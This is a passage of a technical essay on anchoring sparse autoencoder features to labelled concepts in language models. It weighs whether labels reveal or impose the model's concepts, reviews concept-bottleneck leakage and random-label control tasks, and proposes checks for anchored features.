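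Using the labels after training gives the researcher a feature whose direction the SAE learned from a large amount of text, and the researcher can look up where else it fires. Ten labels are too few to show that the feature fires on everything its name covers. A feature that misses 10% of French texts has a 35% chance of firing on all ten examples. If the dictionary has split French across several features, the best match may cover only part of it, and if the dictionary has no French feature, labelling after training can't add one.

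**Computing a direction.** The difference of means works even if the SAE has no French feature. Suppose the activations for each French text and its translation differ by the French direction, with length 1, plus an unrelated part, also of length 1, that is perpendicular to the French direction and to the unrelated parts of the other pairs. Averaging ten pairs shrinks the unrelated part to $1/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.32, so the result is about 18° from the true direction. The researcher gets a usable detector almost immediately, but doesn't learn what else is in the activation.

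**Anchoring.** The anchor is the same vector, with the same 18° error, but training on unlabelled text can correct it. The table gives the error that remains, under the same assumptions as the earlier calculation for a misplaced anchor.

| Share of tokens in French | Difference of means | Anchored feature, weight 0.01 | Anchored feature, weight 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 18° | 1° | 15° |
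| 1% | 18° | 6° | 17° |
| 0.1% | 18° | 15° | 18° |

With a weak anchor, training corrects most of the error if French is common. But an ordinary SAE probably already has a good feature for a common concept, and the researcher could find it with the same 20 labels. If French is rare, the anchored feature ends up close to the difference of means, which the researcher could have computed without training an SAE. With a weight of 1, which Tang and colleagues used on images, the anchored feature stays close to the difference of means in every row.

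Anchoring also has more settings to tune. The researcher must choose the anchor's weight, and trying each value requires training another SAE. If all 20 labels were used for anchoring, none are left for comparing the results.

Anchoring is most likely to help with concepts that an ordinary SAE misses or splits, but that are common enough for unlabelled text to correct the anchor. To test this, a researcher could train SAEs with and without the anchor from the same seeds, give all three methods the same 20 labels, and compare the results on new French and English texts about subjects that the labelled examples didn't cover.

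## Does an anchored feature reveal the model's concept or impose the labeller's?

If an anchored feature fires on every new French text and on nothing else, the name "French" accurately describes the inputs that activate it. The name could still misdescribe how the language model represents those inputs, because the labels may have created a unit that the model doesn't have.

### Training can make a feature match a label

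GPT-2's activations have 768 dimensions, enough for a single set of encoder weights to split 20 texts into almost any two groups. There are about a million ways to mark the texts "yes" or "no", and the encoder can fit nearly all of them, whether the marks stand for French or come from tossing a coin. Testing the feature on new texts would show if the marks were random. But a feature for a real property could pass that test even if the model ignores the property, and activations often carry such properties.

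The model may also divide concepts differently from the labeller. Suppose it represents French vocabulary as (1, 0) and French grammar as (0, 1), and never combines them into one concept. French texts usually have both, so an anchor averaged over those texts has the direction (0.71, 0.71). The anchored feature detects French well, but the labeller is the one who grouped vocabulary and grammar together.

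Yang and colleagues accept part of this objection. They see AlignSAE as evidence that GPT-2 holds information about the concepts that is easy to read out. But they describe the one-to-one match between concepts and slots as "a product of the supervised training objective", so the match need not reflect the model's own structure.

### Do names given afterwards avoid the problem?

Naming features after training also imposes human words. An explainer has to describe a feature in an ordinary sentence, even if the model's unit corresponds to no ordinary concept. Explainers have also produced accurate descriptions of features from networks with random weights.

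Anchoring a feature commits the researcher to a claim before the results are in. Someone who tries 20 names for a finished feature, each with a 5% chance of passing a small test by luck, has a 64% chance that at least one will pass. With an anchor, the researcher tests only one name. The advantage is limited because a researcher can also use fresh examples to test a name chosen after training.

Stating a hypothesis in advance normally makes a test more convincing because the statement doesn't affect the result, but an anchor is a hypothesis that does affect it. If an SAE trained without labels has a feature that matches French on fresh texts, the match is a discovery about the activations, whereas a feature anchored to French may match because of the anchoring penalty. The evidence for an anchored feature therefore has to come from tests that its training didn't directly optimise for.

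The objection also assumes that the model has its own concepts, which an anchor could miss. Peng and colleagues' work on atomic features gives some reason to think it does. When they trained SAEs on five different collections of texts, any two SAEs shared 26–59% of their features. Principal component analysis, an older way to find directions in data, mostly produced no overlap and never more than 15%. For the shared features, at least, the model probably has a direction that an anchor can match or miss.

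### Concept units that hold more than their concept

A similar problem arises in image classifiers whose internal units have human labels. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes a network in two parts. The first part predicts concepts such as bone spurs from an X-ray, and the second predicts the severity of arthritis using only those concept predictions. Researchers can train the second part on the true concepts (independent training), train it on the predictions of the already trained first part (sequential training), or train both parts together (joint training).

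The design is meant to show people which concepts led to a prediction, but this fails if the units also carry other information. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested for this leakage with 36,369 X-rays and ten medical concepts. They trained models with one concept unit each and compared them with an "oracle" that received the concept's true value. The table gives the typical error in predicting severity using three of the concepts individually and all ten together.

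| Model | Concept 1 | Concept 7 | Concept 10 | All ten concepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joint | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Oracle | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

With concept 10 alone, the joint model had just over half the oracle's error. A unit that held only the concept could not have done so well, so joint training must have put other information about severity into that unit.

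Margeloiu and colleagues found that, in photographs of birds, the unit for wing pattern responded to the whole bird and the unit for leg colour didn't focus on the leg. This also happened with independent training. One likely reason is that every photograph of a species had the same concept labels, so a unit could predict leg colour correctly by recognising the species. Margeloiu and colleagues caution that the methods for locating what a unit responds to may be unreliable.

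Leakage can occur even when the units have never been trained on the final task. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits, then trained two units to detect 4s and 5s, so the right answer was always "no". They froze the units and trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only the units' outputs. The second network was right 69% of the time, whereas the true concept labels would have allowed only 50%.

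The second network could do this because the units output probabilities. A unit might give one digit a 1% chance of being a 4 and another digit 3%. Neither is likely to be a 4, but the difference reflects something about the digits' shapes. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) explains that a concept score is a projection of the data, which preserves some of the data's structure. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even meaningless concepts, defined by random boundaries, leaked information in this way.

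In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues trained models to predict whether at least two of three independent yes-or-no concepts were present. Someone who knows only two of the concepts has to guess in half the cases, which limits the AUC to 0.875. A jointly trained network with units for two concepts reached 0.999, and each unit also predicted the missing third concept with an AUC of about 0.75. The researchers then added an unlabelled unit to hold the third concept, but that unit didn't reliably learn it. An SAE has thousands of free features instead of one, but this result is a reason not to assume that they will keep information about other concepts out of an anchored feature.

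### Why accuracy and decorrelation can miss leakage

Concept accuracy is a poor test for leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that both identified every concept in a set of images correctly and did the final task almost perfectly. When the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, one network matched a classifier trained on the true concepts, but the other scored 67 percentage points lower because it had relied on extra information in the predictions.

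Parisini and colleagues measure the extra information about a target $y$ as

$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c, y) - I(c, y)}{H(y)}\right),$$

where $c$ is the true concept, $\hat c$ is the unit's output, $I$ is mutual information (how much one quantity reveals about another), and $H(y)$ is the initial uncertainty about $y$. If the true concept removes 30% of the uncertainty and the unit removes 50%, the leakage is 0.2. For an anchored SAE, $c$ could be the French label, $\hat c$ the French feature and $y$ whether the text is a recipe.

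Härle and colleagues' monosemanticity score measures whether other features also identify the concept. It doesn't measure this kind of leakage, in which the reserved feature carries information about other things.

AlignSAE's value loss encourages the slots to carry extra information, because it rewards the university slot for indicating which university is the answer, not only that the question is about a university. The slots also share information with one another. Yang and colleagues report an average mutual information gap of 0.173 for the six concepts, whereas perfectly clean on-or-off slots for six equally common concepts would score about 0.93. Other slots can therefore reveal a good deal about a concept even if the correct slot is always the strongest.

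Decorrelation removes only some of this shared information. Suppose a slot takes the values 0, 1 and 2 equally often, and a free feature takes the values 1, 0 and 1 in those three cases. Their covariance is zero, so AlignSAE's decorrelation loss is zero, yet the slot completely determines the free feature. Mahinpei and colleagues found the same problem in a network trained to decorrelate its concepts. They could still predict each concept from the parts of the code assigned to the others.

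*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) proposes a stricter rule, in which each unit must be predictable from its concept alone. In an SAE, this rule would push the French feature towards activating equally strongly on all French texts. That would conflict with reconstruction if the activations contain more of the French direction in some texts than in others. Not everyone considers leakage a fault, as the title of *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) shows.

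### Arbitrary labels as a control

If an arbitrary label is as easy to anchor as a real one, successful anchoring provides little information about the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019) developed a similar test for probes in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained probes to predict these labels instead. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones.

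| Probe | Accuracy on real labels | Accuracy on random labels | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real labels, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can learn nearly any labelling of the words. The control can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

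SAE features are closer to the linear probe, but a rough calculation shows that arbitrary anchors can work for them too. Suppose each word's activation is a random unit vector in 768 dimensions that stays the same in every sentence. Someone picks ten words at random, calls them a concept, and averages their activations to get an anchor, which is then scaled to length one. Each of the ten words scores about 0.32 against the anchor. Other words score 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.04, so a threshold of 0.16 separates the two groups almost perfectly. With 100 random words and a suitable threshold, the feature would still classify about 92% of words correctly, both on and off the list.

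A feature anchored to a random list of words would pass a test on new sentences containing those words, although nothing in the model groups them together. It would fail on new words, because a random list has no pattern that determines which other words belong. A test of a French feature should therefore include French words that appear in none of the anchor examples.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that reached 74.48% on random parts of speech, which would make it the least selective of those compared, although other tests pointed the other way. The paper questions the assumption that activations can't contain information about random labels. If activations identify the word, they contain what a probe needs to look up the word's random label. For anchors, a high score on a random-label control therefore shows that a successful match proves little, but not whether the information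 came from the model or from training.

Researchers still use control tasks, and some now design them to test for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests probes that might succeed just by recognising how far along a chain of reasoning a state is. One of its controls shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUC for one model and 0.263 for another. If a feature anchored to French might really detect recipes, the equivalent control shuffles the French and English labels among recipes and, separately, among other texts. If the real labels do no better than the shuffled ones, the feature is tracking the subject of the text.

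### Six checks for an anchored feature

| Check | Test for a French feature | Explanation that a pass counts against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unseen contexts | Try new subjects and new French words | The feature learned a list of examples |
| Near-miss negatives | Try Spanish texts and English recipes | It responds to a similar or accompanying concept |
| Arbitrary-label anchors | Repeat the training with random groups of words | The method works equally well for any label |
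| Untrained network | Repeat it on a copy of the model with random weights | The words alone explain the match |
| Deletion and insertion | Remove or add the feature and observe the output | The model doesn't use this direction |
| Agreement across seeds | Retrain with other seeds and other labelled examples | The match was luck |

The arbitrary anchors should have as many examples as the real one, and their words should be about as common. The real anchor should then do clearly better than they do. It should also do clearly better than a French anchor on the untrained network, which may well detect the words in its own examples, much as in the random-word calculation.

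Deleting the anchored direction can wrongly suggest that the model doesn't use the concept, or that it does. In the example with separate directions for vocabulary and grammar, removing the anchored direction from (1, 0) leaves (0.5, −0.5). Half of the vocabulary signal remains, and a new probe could find it. If the output stays French, the model may be using what remains. As the subtitle of *Refit the Probe* (2026) states, ablating a single direction is not a test of necessity. Training a new probe after the deletion shows whether the concept is still readable. If the output changes, the deletion may just have damaged the text, so researchers should also delete a random direction of similar strength for comparison.

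Agreement across seeds is weak evidence if a strong penalty pulls every SAE towards the same anchor. Computing the anchors from separate sets of labelled texts is a stricter test. Looking for the anchored direction in SAEs trained without labels is more convincing still, because the labels can't be the reason the same feature keeps appearing there.

### Which checks have the anchoring studies run?

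| Check | Study | Test | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unseen contexts | Yang and colleagues | New wordings of questions about the same people | Correct slot strongest in 91% of cases |
| Near-miss negatives | Härle and colleagues | Related kinds of private information | Weak activation on each other's words |
| Deletion | Fraser and Wielopolski | Removing red | Cyan also lost until they added repulsion |
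| Insertion | Yang and colleagues | Swapping one attribute for another | 84.7% success on one-step questions |
| Insertion | Härle and colleagues | Steering with reserved features | Modest gains over an ordinary SAE |
| Agreement across seeds | Fraser and Wielopolski | 60 colour autoencoders | Red in the intended place every time |

The main experiments in these studies and in Tang and colleagues' work don't include untrained networks or anchors with arbitrary labels, the two checks that address the objection most directly.

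AlignSAE includes tests close to the untrained-network check. Binding at layer 0 was little better than guessing, so labels can't bind slots to information that isn't in the activations. In the two-step task, Yang and colleagues compared binding at different stages of GPT-2's training. For the first step, binding rose from 38% at epoch 10 to 100% at epoch 40, so it depends on what the model has learned. But binding levelled off well before GPT-2 became good at answering new questions, so the slots could apparently detect the relations before the model could use them reliably.

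The swaps are stronger evidence that the slots correspond to something GPT-2 uses. The university slot adds the same vector whoever the question is about, so that vector can't contain the answer. If GPT-2 names that person's university, out of 341 in the data set's vocabulary, its later layers must have retrieved the fact. The swaps don't show that GPT-2 has exactly one direction for each attribute, or that it normally uses the slot's direction.

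Yang and colleagues also compared steering with the correct slot and with a wrong one, measuring perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The correct slot reduced perplexity by more than five orders of magnitude, to about 3,438, while wrong slots left it high. This is the right comparison, but the starting perplexity must have been above 300 million. Guessing evenly among GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens would give about 50,000, so the test began from a badly disrupted model or an unusual measurement.

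Researchers could easily test AlignSAE with arbitrary labels by dividing the 1,000 fictional people into six random groups and training each slot to recognise one group. The test with new wordings might not reveal that these groups are arbitrary, because it uses the same people. If the arbitrary slots scored as well as the original ones, the 91% in the table would be weak evidence about GPT-2's concepts.

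On the artificial benchmark, Tang and colleagues used the true directions as anchors, so those results show only what correct anchors can do. Anchoring 30 directions that don't exist in the data would test whether the SAE keeps false anchors. For images, they could run a similar test with anchors computed from random groups of photographs instead of classes. In the earlier illustration, where class averages share a large component, a random group's average would have a cosine of about 0.98 with every class's average. That is above the 0.95 threshold used on the artificial benchmark, so meaningless anchors could appear to recover all 1,000 classes.

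Fraser and Wielopolski meant to impose the labeller's concept on the colour network itself, so the objection applies differently to their work. Deleting red confirmed that the network used that concept. An SAE anchor, by contrast, leaves the language model unchanged, so if the model has no unit for French, anchoring a feature to French won't give the model one.
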